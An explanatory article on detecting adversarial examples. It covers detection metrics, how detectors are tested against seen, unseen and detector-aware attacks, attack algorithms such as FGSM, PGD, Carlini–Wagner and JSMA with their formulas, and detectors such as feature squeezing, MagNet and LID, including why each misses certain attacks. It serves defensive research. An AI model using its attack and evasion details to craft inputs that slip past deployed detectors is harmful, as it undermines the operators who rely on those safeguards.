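# Why a detector of adversarial inputs can catch one attack and miss another

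## What a detector does and how it is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A detector is a second program that scores every input to the model and flags those whose score passes a threshold. Whether the model sorts photographs, rates film reviews or answers questions, the detector only has to tell altered inputs from unaltered ones. Researchers have proposed many detectors, and the published results tend to look good, at least against the attacks the researchers chose for the test.

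### Adversarial examples in images and text

The standard example is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising objects, labelled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved each pixel value up or down by a tiny fixed amount, in whichever direction raised the network's error. The amount matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet's answer went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). Because the network was more confident in the wrong answer, a detector that looked for low-confidence predictions would have missed this image.

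An attacker can't change a word in a text invisibly. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a program that finds the words that most influence a classifier's answer and swaps them for near-synonyms until the answer flips. One film-review sentence in the paper complains of characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally" estranged from reality. When "contrived situations" becomes "engineered circumstances" and "totally" becomes "fully", the classifier gives the sentence the opposite label. In a sample of 100 altered film-review sentences, human raters gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time.

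Some researchers question whether word swaps like these are fair attacks. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT, a widely used language model. They combined human ratings of individual swaps with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. If they are right, some of the model's apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because the swaps changed what the sentences meant, and a detector that flags the altered sentences may only be detecting clumsy English.

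*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that the field has no standard definition of an adversarial example, that the change to the input need not be small, and that an attempt to fool the model can fail. Detector tests usually exclude failed attempts. For instance, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) defines the detection rate as the share of *successful* adversarial examples that the detector catches. A test that includes failed attempts measures something slightly different, even if its result is also called a detection rate.

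### Score, threshold and training data

A detector gives each input x a score s(x) and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The inventive part of a detector is how it computes s(x). For example, the detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) takes 43 measurements of how a model that matches images to text responds to a picture, then uses a small neural network to turn them into one score.

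The threshold τ is a separate choice, which developers commonly make using only clean inputs. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set τ so that clean inputs produce about that rate. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses a target of 2%, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) uses 5%.

Detectors also differ in the data that go into the score. Developers fit a supervised detector to examples of both clean and attacked inputs, and an unsupervised detector to clean inputs only. The supervised kind has the advantage of direct evidence about what an attack does to an input. The worry is that it learns the quirks of that one attack. An unsupervised detector can't overfit to an attack in this way, but it has only a picture of what is normal, and it works only if attacked inputs depart from that picture. (Setting the threshold on clean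 data does not make a detector unsupervised. The sparse-autoencoder firewall does exactly that, yet its developers used attacked images to pick out the features that feed the score.)

### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that do. Here is an invented detector with scores from 0 to 100 and an alarm above 50, facing two different attacks:

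| Inputs | Scores | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10, 20, 30, 40, 70 | 1 of 5 |
| Attack A | 35, 60, 80, 90 | 3 of 4 |
| Attack B | 5, 15, 25, 45 | 0 of 4 |

The FPR is 20%. The TPR is 75% against attack A and zero against attack B. Raising the threshold to 75 would remove the false alarm but lower the TPR against attack A to 50%. The FPR depends on the clean inputs and the threshold, not on the attack, so a detector can meet its false-alarm target and still miss every input from attack B.

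Even a low FPR can produce many false alarms in a real service. If 10,000 honest inputs arrive each day, a 5% FPR means 500 false alarms a day, even when nobody is attacking. If ten attacks also arrive and the detector catches nine, someone has 509 alarms to review, of which fewer than 2% are real. Accuracy is misleading here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 10,000 of the 10,010 inputs, or 99.9%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warns against accuracy for this reason.

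The most common summary number, AUROC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. (The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves.) As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the estimate is the share of all pairs of one attacked and one clean input in which the attacked input scores higher, with ties counted as half. The invented detector has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs for attack A. The attacked input that scored 35 ranks above three clean inputs, the one that scored 60 ranks above four, and the ones that scored 80 and 90 each rank above all five. The attacked input therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

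AUROC can make a detector look better than it is in practice, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far reduced their detector to its most basic group of measurements, its AUROC was still 94.7%, but at a 5% FPR it caught only 74.1% of the attacked images. The full detector's AUROC was only four points higher, at 98.7%, but it caught 92.85% at the same FPR, so it missed about one attack in fourteen instead of about one in four.

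For attack B the AUROC is 7 of 20, or 0.35. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate attacked inputs as *more* normal than clean ones. This happens with real detectors. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) tested scores that treat a model's uncertainty as a warning sign. The test attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in many small steps. As in the panda example, it left the model very confident in the wrong answer, so the attacked images looked safer than the originals. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports more extreme cases. It tested detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, and several had AUROCs below 0.01 against PGD.

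An AUROC that close to 0 means the detector separates the two groups almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. Flipping the score, so that the detector flags images that look too normal, would correct the order. The uncertainty study tried this, but notes that it works only for someone who already knows that this attack makes the model overconfident, and that an attacker could easily keep the confidence close to its original level. In the invented example, flipping the score raises the AUROC against attack B from 0.35 to 0.65 but lowers it against attack A from 0.85 to 0.15.

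### Three questions a test can ask

A detector can be tested on three kinds of attack. A seen attack is one whose examples the developers used to build the detector, and an unseen attack is one they left out. In a detector-aware attack, the attacker tries to fool the model and the detector together. These tests place very different demands on a detector, but a single "detection rate" in an abstract could refer to any of them.

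Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran all three tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Besides PGD, their attacks included Carlini–Wagner (CW), which looks for a small change that is still enough to flip the answer, and a "flow" attack that bends the image slightly. The figures are AUROCs in percent:

| Test attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained on PGD only | Detector-aware version of the attack |
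|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9 | (same detector) | 82.4 |
| CW | 99.6 | 90.4 | 78.6 |
| Flow | 99.9 | 96.6 | 76.9 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment with a slightly different set-up, so the exact size of the final drop is uncertain, but the downward trend is clear enough. The results in the first column alone would make the problem look nearly solved.

Testing a detector on several attacks does not always show how it handles unseen ones. In *NeuroTrace* (2026), one detector trains on a mixture of attacks and is then tested on each of them separately. This shows whether a single detector can handle several attacks but, as the paper notes, not whether it can handle unseen ones, because every attack was in the training mixture. A subtler problem arises when the "new" attack closely resembles the training attack. The verifier in *Learning to Verify* trained on PGD and did about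 as well against two other attacks that, like PGD, cap the change to any single pixel. Against a CW-style attack, which limits the overall size of the change instead, the pattern was different and varied by dataset. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise against testing only on the training attack or padding the list with near-duplicates.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested how well network intrusion detectors catch kinds of attack they were not trained on, though most of the hostile traffic it used does not consist of adversarial examples in the sense used here. The study withheld six families of attack from training, one at a time, and measured detection at a 1% FPR. The best of four supervised detectors caught 76.2% of the withheld attacks on average, and the worst caught 22.8%. Distributed denial of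 service was the only withheld family that all four caught easily, plausibly because ordinary denial-of-service traffic was still in the training data. When the researchers trained one of the neural networks five times, changing only the random seed, it caught 88.2% of an unseen botnet's traffic in one run and none of it in the other four.

### Why the choice of test attack matters

An average over ordinary test data helps predict how a model will do on similar data in the future. Attacks are different because the attacker chooses which one to use. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives the example of an imaginary model whose error rates under three attacks are 3%, 11% and 99%. The average is about 38%, but an attacker who can try all three will use the third, so the figure that matters is 99%. The same applies to a detector's misses. Adding more easy attacks to the test would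 improve the average without making the detector any better at catching attacks.

Averages can also hide which of two detectors is better against a given attack. *KoALA* (2025) compares its own method with two unsupervised detectors, feature squeezing and MagNet, on three attacks with the same limit on the change to each pixel: PGD, CW and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack behind the panda. Feature squeezing caught 100% of the PGD examples, 5% of the FGSM examples and 14% of the CW examples. MagNet caught 0%, 55% and 72%. Their averages, about 40% and 42%, make the two detectors look equally mediocre. A paper that tested only on PGD would have ranked feature squeezing far above MagNet, and one that tested only on CW would have ranked them the other way round. The table gives no false-alarm rates for either detector, and results of 0% and 100% from a competitor's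 experiment deserve some suspicion, so the comparison is better used as an illustration than as a verdict on the two methods.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far found a smaller reversal. It is harder to dismiss because they measured it with AUROC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold. They compared their detector with a simple baseline, the probability that the model gives to its top answer. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image collection, with one of their three image models, the detector's AUROC on PGD was 94.65%, compared with 89.42% for the baseline. On CW, the detector scored lower than the baseline, 91.68% to 99.50%, even though they had trained it anew on CW examples.

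Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) argue in *MEAD* that testing with a single known attack makes detectors look better than they are and biases comparisons between them. They propose running several attacks on each input at once. This still doesn't test a detector against an attacker who studies it first. Carlini and colleagues consider it necessary, but far from sufficient, for a defence to withstand attacks that weren't designed to get around it.

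Why does the same detector catch one attack and miss another, and why can changing only the attack reverse which of two detectors performs better? Which of the proposed explanations does the evidence support?

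## Image attacks and the traces they leave

Every attack on an image classifier combines a way of searching for a change to the image with a limit on that change. Together they affect four properties a detector might pick up: how large the change is, how many pixels it touches, how confident the classifier is in its wrong answer, and how far the image lands past the decision boundary (the surface in the space of possible images where the classifier's answer switches). Some of these properties follow from an attack's formula. Researchers have measured others, usually on a handful of networks. The rest are inferred, often from which detectors worked.

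### Measuring the size of a change

In a grey image of 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker can make a total change of 1 by adding 0.01 to every pixel or 0.25 to four of them.

| Norm | What it measures | Spread over 100 pixels | Put into 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 100 | 4 |
| L1 | Sum of the changes | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.1 | 0.5 |
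| L∞ | Largest change to any one pixel | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Both changes have the same L1 size, but the concentrated one is five times as large by L2 and 25 times as large by L∞. A perturbation budget, usually written ε, is a cap on one of these numbers. A common L∞ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file (about 0.031). This budget allows the spread-out change but not the concentrated one, while a limit of ten changed pixels allows only the concentrated one.

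Good results under one norm therefore don't carry over to another. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) found that networks behave differently under L0 and L∞ attacks, and argued that robustness tests need to include both.

### Attacks that spend a budget: FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack behind the panda, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

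J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is when the correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ describes how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a detector has to detect a faint change of the same size, ε, in every pixel except those that reach black or white first or have no effect on the loss.

The pattern also tends to add fine, pixel-to-pixel variation. In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a detector on the idea that adversarial changes amplify this high-frequency content. It computes 51 numbers from the image, covering features such as frequencies, edges and texture, and uses no information from the classifier. When it was trained and tested on the same attacks, its accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.75%, so at least some attacks leave a clear trace in the pixels.

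FGSM can make a classifier very confident in wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one network got 89.4% of the attacked inputs wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But the attack relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide to larger changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports an error rate of only 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for pixel changes of 2 to 32 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10, Aldahdooh and colleagues found that a classifier still got 14.5% of images right under FGSM at 8/255, and that quadrupling the change to 32/255 only lowered this to 11.3%.

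The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x′ᵢ₊₁ = clip(x′ᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x′ᵢ, y))), starting from x′₀ = x

The clip operation pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way but starts from a random point within the budget, and may restart several times. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a widely used software library, implements BIM as PGD without the random start. PGD also has L1 and L2 versions, which cap the overall change instead of the change to each pixel.

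Iteration makes an attack much stronger. At the same 8/255 budget, PGD cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.8%. PGD also tends to make the classifier increasingly certain of the wrong answer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced PGD in this form, treats the attack as maximising the loss within the budget, so the search keeps raising the loss after the label flips. The uncertainty study in the previous section measured this overconfidence directly.

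It is harder to establish whether the image also lands far past the boundary. Granese and colleagues plotted this for a toy classifier of points on a plane. PGD with the usual loss moved points into the other class's region, while a different objective left them where the classifier was least certain. For real images, which have thousands of dimensions, the distance past the boundary is inferred from the classifier's high confidence.

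PGD's reputation for leaving a large trace comes in large part from the perturbation limit, ε, that testers choose. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) searched for the smallest ε at which the iterated attack could push CIFAR-10 images into a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack succeeded every time, with an average ε of 0.014, or less than 4/255. A tester who runs the attack at 8/255 is using more than twice the ε that network required on average.

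The choice of norm matters just as much. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7. In the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues, PGD with an L2 limit of 0.25 left the classifier with 14.0% accuracy, about the same as FGSM at 8/255, even though the FGSM change is about seven times as large in L2 distance.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change: DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner

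DeepFool starts from a simplification: it treats the decision boundary as flat. If a classifier decides between two classes by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest route to the boundary is the perpendicular one:

δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w

For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the classifier favours the right answer by 50 points. Darkening the first pixel by one step removes 3 points, and darkening the second removes 4. The perpendicular route darkens them by 6 and 8 steps (6 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 50), for an L2 distance of 10. FGSM changes both by the same amount, 7.14 steps, which lowers the L∞ distance from 8 to 7.14 but raises the L2 distance to about 10.1. An attack that changes only one pixel would darken the second by 12.5 steps. Each attack makes the smallest change by its own norm, so the norm determines much of the pattern a detector has to pick up.

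A real network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool steps to a flat approximation of it, recomputes the approximation and repeats until the label changes. It then stops, leaving the image just past the boundary.

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack weighs the size of the change against success in a single optimisation problem. For a target class t, its L2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

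Z(x′)ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i, before it converts the scores into probabilities. While some other class beats the target, f is positive, and the attacker can lower it by closing the gap. Once the target leads by κ, a larger lead does not lower f any further, so the attacker can improve the result only by making the change to the image smaller. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker searches for the smallest c that works. With κ = 0, the target and the next-highest class end up nearly tied. A larger κ pushes the image further past the boundary, which researchers call a high-confidence attack.

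The resulting changes are small. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker could pick the easiest wrong class, Carlini and Wagner measured an average L2 distance of 0.17 for their attack and 0.85 for DeepFool, and both attacks always succeeded. The size of the change also depends on the target class. On ImageNet, their attack needed an average distance of 0.32 to reach any wrong class, 0.96 to reach a random one, and 2.22 to reach the class the network considered least likely. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) illustrates a least likely class with a dog that the network must mistake for an aeroplane. If a paper reports results on "CW" without naming the target, readers can't tell which of these sizes it tested, and the largest is about seven times the smallest.

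A description of the Carlini-Wagner attack also needs to include κ and c. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 and tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 steps for each. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used κ = 10, a single value of c and 200 steps. With κ = 10, the attack has to make a wrong class score well above the others, whereas κ = 0 allows a near-tie.

An image past the decision boundary gets low confidence only if it is very close to the boundary. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from original images to adversarial ones and found that the target class's raw score rose almost linearly, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve. That curve can be so steep that a small further change to the image takes the classifier from undecided to nearly certain. For one of the loss functions they tried, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example,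 roughly 500,000 times larger.

The confidence trace also depends on the images. With one image model, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's confidence baseline was mediocre at detecting CW on CIFAR-10 (AUROC 70.4%) but nearly perfect on Tiny-ImageNet (99.98%). For PGD, the AUROCs were 90.0% and 99.4%.

### Attacks on a few pixels or one region: JSMA, EAD and patches

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes pixels two at a time. For each pair, the attacker uses the gradient to compute α, the effect on the target class's score, and β, the combined effect on all the other classes' scores. Among pairs with positive α and negative β, the attacker picks the one with the largest −α·β and pushes both pixels to an extreme value. The attacker repeats this until the label changes or the number of changed pixels reaches a cap.

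A detector then has to find a few conspicuous pixels in an otherwise untouched image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Carlini and Wagner counted an average of 56 changed pixels for JSMA. The L0 version of their attack needed only 16. It works in the opposite direction from JSMA, starting with every pixel and ruling out the least useful ones until the attack no longer succeeds. They describe the resulting changes as visible to the eye, unlike most of their L2 changes. On ImageNet's larger images, JSMA's search over every pair of pixels would take about 2³⁶ operations per step, so they counted it as a failure there.

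The elastic-net attack (EAD) sits between the sparse attacks and CW. It adds an L1 penalty to the CW problem and minimises

c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁

Here β is a weight, unrelated to the β in JSMA. After each step, the attacker shrinks every pixel's change by a fixed amount and sets the smallest changes to zero. When β = 0, this is the CW attack. As β grows, the change should move into fewer pixels, each altered more. The number of pixels depends on β and the network, so this expected trace is an inference from the formula.

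Patch attacks keep the changed pixels together. Masked PGD, as *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* describes it, runs the usual PGD update but applies it only inside a chosen rectangle:

x′ᵢ₊₁ = clip(x′ᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x′ᵢ, y)[patch]))

A patch attack changes only the pixels inside a rectangle. An 8 × 8 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers one-sixteenth of it. A detector that averages some measurement over the whole image would probably dilute the trace, while one that looks at small regions might find a sharp edge around the patch, though both of these are guesses rather than results.

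### Attacks that only send queries: Square and HopSkipJump

Every attack described so far needs the classifier's gradients. An attacker who can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs must find adversarial images another way.

The Square attack uses trial and error. The attacker changes the colour of a randomly placed square, within the budget, and keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead in probability over its nearest rival. The search produces overlapping coloured blocks, which ought to have straight edges that a detector could find.

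The size of a change may be a more important trace than its shape, at least in the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues. They gave Square budgets of 32/255 to 80/255, several times the usual 8/255. On CIFAR-10, MagNet, which checks how well a network trained on clean images can rebuild the input, caught 94% of the Square examples and fewer than 1% of the PGD examples at 8/255. It also caught 3% of FGSM examples at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255, so the different budgets alone could explain the whole gap between Square and PGD, even if MagNet doesn't react to square-shaped changes in particular.

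HopSkipJump needs even less information, only the classifier's final label. The attacker starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, perhaps one full of noise, and moves it towards the original until it is almost at the boundary where the label would switch back. The attacker then tries many small random changes and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads away from the boundary. The attacker takes a step in that direction, then moves the image towards the original again. Each round should bring the image closer to the original, so the size of the final change depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

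A detector based partly on the classifier's uncertainty caught 85% of the HopSkipJump examples on a dataset of house numbers, but 28% on CIFAR-10 and none on Tiny-ImageNet. Aldahdooh and colleagues had expected it to do well, because the attack is built to produce images close to the boundary, where a classifier should be uncertain. They attribute the poor results to the classifier's uncertainty staying low on the harder datasets. The steep probability curve that Carlini and Wagner found makes this plausible. But the detector also relied on an estimate of how common the image's features are, so its failure is weak evidence about the classifier's confidence.

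### Attacks that move the image

A spatial attack looks for the shift and rotation that raise the classifier's loss the most:

maximise J(T(x; u, v, θ), y) over the shifts u and v and the angle θ

The operation T moves the image, and the budget limits the distance and angle of the movement, not the change to each pixel. A norm of the pixel changes can be a badly misleading measure of how different the image looks. Shifting a chessboard pattern of single black and white pixels by one pixel changes every value by the maximum possible amount, although the picture looks almost the same.

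Aldahdooh and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, and their classifier still got 53% of the images right, so the attack is weak compared with PGD. They give the classifier's training on shifted and rotated images as one reason it still made fairly confident predictions on the attacked ones. The attack adds no noise, so a detector that relies on noise has little to detect. It may instead pick up blank corners or the slight blur from redrawing the image at an angle, though this too is an inference.

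The flow attack used by Vashagh and Razavi-Far moves each pixel by its own small distance. A penalty keeps the movements of neighbouring pixels similar, so the attack bends the image instead of rotating it.

### AutoAttack and the attacks still in use

AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third looks for a minimal change, and the fourth is Square. The standard version runs them in order and gives each attack only the images that the earlier ones failed to flip.

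AutoAttack is a demanding test for a classifier trained to resist attacks, but perhaps a less varied test for a detector. If ordinary PGD defeats an undefended classifier on 99% of images, AutoAttack's last two attacks have almost no images left to attack, and nearly every example in the test set comes from a PGD variant. One result fits this explanation. On CIFAR-10 with one image model, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's PGD-trained detector had an AUROC of 97.8% on AutoAttack, higher than on any of the other three attacks it had not seen. On Tiny-ImageNet, they replaced the standard version of AutoAttack with a 20-step iterative fallback, which is an even less diverse test.

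All these attacks date from before 2025, and several are still standard. Yang and colleagues tested their 2025 detector on FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. In 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far used PGD, CW, AutoAttack, the flow attack and MI-FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM that builds up momentum from step to step. Both papers used PGD and CW. PGD has largely replaced BIM, which is nearly identical. Neither paper ran JSMA, EAD, DeepFool, HopSkipJump or a patch attack, so their results provide little evidence about changes confined to a few pixels or a small region.

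| Family | How it searches | Norm or limit | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step along the sign of the gradient | L∞ | Equal change to nearly every pixel (by construction); often high confidence (measured) |
| BIM, PGD | Many small steps, clipped to the budget | Usually L∞; PGD also L1 or L2 | High confidence (measured for PGD); far past the boundary (inferred) |
| DeepFool | Repeated shortest steps to a flattened boundary | L2 | Small change (measured); just past the boundary (by construction) |
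| CW | Minimises size and the target's shortfall together | L2; also L0 and L∞ | Very small change (measured); near a tie if κ = 0, further past if κ is larger (by construction) |
| JSMA | Picks the most useful pair of pixels at each step | L0 | Few pixels changed (measured), each to an extreme value (by construction) |
| EAD | CW with an added L1 penalty | L1 and L2 | Fewer changed pixels than CW, each changed more (inferred) |
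| Masked PGD | PGD inside a rectangle | L∞ within the patch | No change outside the patch (by construction); sharp edges around it (inferred) |
| Square | Random coloured squares, kept if they help | L∞ or L2 | Visible block edges (inferred) |
| HopSkipJump | Follows the boundary using labels only | L2 or L∞ | Close to the boundary (by construction); confidence uncertain |
| Spatial, flow | Shifts, turns or bends the image | Distance, angle or smoothness | Little added noise but a large pixel-by-pixel difference (inferred) |
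| AutoAttack | Two PGD variants, a minimal-change attack, then Square | Usually L∞ | Mostly like PGD on an undefended classifier (inferred) |

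## What each kind of detector measures

A detector can respond only to the traces of an attack that affect its score. Every design therefore rests on an assumption about attacked inputs, and that assumption usually suggests an attack that the detector should miss. The detector may still catch that attack, because real networks don't always behave as its designers expected.

### Feature squeezing

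Feature squeezing simplifies the image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used three kinds of simplification, or squeezers. One rounds the colours to fewer levels. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, and non-local means averages similar patches from a wider area. The score is the L1 distance between the class probabilities g for the original image and those for the squeezed one:

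s(x) = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

The score runs from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete certainty in one class before squeezing and in another after). With two classes, if squeezing moves a clean image's probabilities from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.85, 0.15), the score is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. If it moves an attacked image's probabilities from (0.20, 0.80) to (0.90, 0.10), the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. With several squeezers, the detector uses the largest score. This lets each squeezer cover a different kind of attack, but one squeezer that damages a clean image is enough to cause a false alarm.

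The method works only if squeezing undoes the attack without changing the model's answers for clean images. Harsh squeezers change those answers too. When Xu and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 colours to one bit per channel, the answers for clean images changed so much that keeping false alarms to 5% required a threshold of 1.9997. At that threshold, the squeezer caught about 1% of attacked images.

Whether squeezing undoes an attack depends on how large the attack's changes are and how many pixels they affect. On MNIST, when every pixel is rounded to black or white, a pixel that an attack has raised from 0.1 to 0.4 becomes 0, as it would have without the attack. Rounding restored the right label for every image from the L∞ version of the CW attack but for none from the L0 version, which changes a few pixels so much that rounding doesn't remove the changes. Median smoothing with a 3 × 3 window,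 which removes isolated specks, restored the right label for 59% to 67% of the L0 images.

In *KoALA*, feature squeezing did far better against PGD than against CW, which is the opposite of what one might expect from how it works. Feature squeezing should miss an attack if the classifier gives the same wrong answer after the image is simplified. This may happen with PGD at a large perturbation budget, because the attack makes the classifier very confident, and with rotation, because a smoothed image is still rotated. DeepFool, or CW with κ = 0, should be easier to catch, because the image ends up so near the decision boundary that a slight change can restore the right answer. Either this reasoning is too simple, or the attack settings in *KoALA* differed from those assumed here.

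### MagNet

Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, also compares an image with a simplified copy, but a neural network makes the copy. This network, an autoencoder, learns to compress clean images and rebuild them. Since it has practised only on clean images, it should rebuild them well and attacked images badly. The score is the reconstruction error:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

Here ae(x) is the rebuilt image. Meng ran one detector with p = 1 and another with p = 2, which gives more weight to large differences in single pixels.

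Reconstruction error does not reliably detect attacks that change the image very little, as Meng acknowledges. MagNet therefore has a second score, which compares the classifier's probabilities for the image and for its rebuilt copy. This is similar to feature squeezing with a learned squeezer. It works poorly when the classifier is very confident, because a large change in the raw scores may then barely change the probabilities. For example, raw scores of 20 and 0 for two classes give the first class a probability of almost 1, and so do raw scores of 10 and 0. To make such changes visible, Meng divides the raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the first class's probability is 0.88 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

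MagNet's published accuracy measures the whole system, not just its detector. Images that raise no alarm still go through an autoencoder before they reach the classifier, and Meng counts an attack as defeated if the classifier then labels the image correctly. The system could therefore have high accuracy even if its detector missed many attacks.

The reconstruction score should miss attacks that make small changes, such as DeepFool, CW with κ = 0 and PGD with a tight budget. It may also miss attacks that change only a few pixels. Aldahdooh and colleagues note that denoisers may leave such pixels unchanged, and a pixel that the autoencoder copies exactly adds nothing to the error. Slight rotations should also go undetected, because a tilted photograph still looks like a photograph. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports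 that MagNet withstands high-confidence CW examples but misses ones made with an L1 penalty. This fits the predictions above, but the reason could be either the size of the change or its concentration in fewer pixels.

### Density and uncertainty

Many detectors use the values computed inside the classifier instead of the pixels. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. Clean images of the same class tend to cluster in this space.

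Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, combine two measurements, a pairing known as KD-BU. The first is kernel density, computed from the features φ in the last hidden layer:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The sum covers the training images xᵢ in the class the classifier predicted for x. A training image very close to x adds nearly 1, a distant one adds nearly 0, and σ determines what counts as close. A low density is suspicious because x has few neighbours in its predicted class.

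The second measurement, Bayesian uncertainty, is how much the classifier's outputs vary across 50 runs, each with some of its units randomly switched off (dropout). High variation means the answer is uncertain.

The two measurements suit different attacks. An attacked image far from the wrong class's cluster has low density. An image close to both the cluster and the decision boundary may have normal density, but the model's answer should vary under dropout. An image close to the cluster and far from the boundary should evade both measurements, and Feinman and colleagues single out this case as a serious difficulty.

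An attack that pushes an image well past the decision boundary can make the classifier's answer steadier and still leave the image in an emptier region than the original. Feinman and colleagues tested this with the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) on CIFAR-10. When they stopped the attack at the first wrong answer, 83% of the attacked images had higher uncertainty than the originals, and 76% had lower density. When they let it run well beyond that point, only 4% had higher uncertainty, but 99% had lower density.

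### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density can be the same in two places where the data have quite different shapes. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a normal point and an adversarial one that have the same density and the same average distance to their neighbours. The normal point has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 1.5, and the adversarial point has one of about 4.4.

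LID estimates how many dimensions the data spread into around a point. If points lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours. If they fill a solid, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in eight times as many. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to rₖ from the input to its k nearest clean images:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

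The LID estimate is 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 for four at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. A high LID means that the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. Multiplying every distance by ten would sharply reduce the kernel density but leave the LID unchanged, because LID depends only on the ratios between distances.

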